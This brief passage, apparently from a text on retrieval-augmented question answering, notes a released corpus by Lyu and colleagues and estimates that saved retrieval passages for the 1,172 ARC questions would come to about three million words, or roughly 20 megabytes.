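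Lyu and colleagues published much of this for other exams and released their corpus. For ARC, the saved passages would take up only about 20 megabytes, since ten passages of 256 words for each of the 1,172 questions come to roughly three million words.
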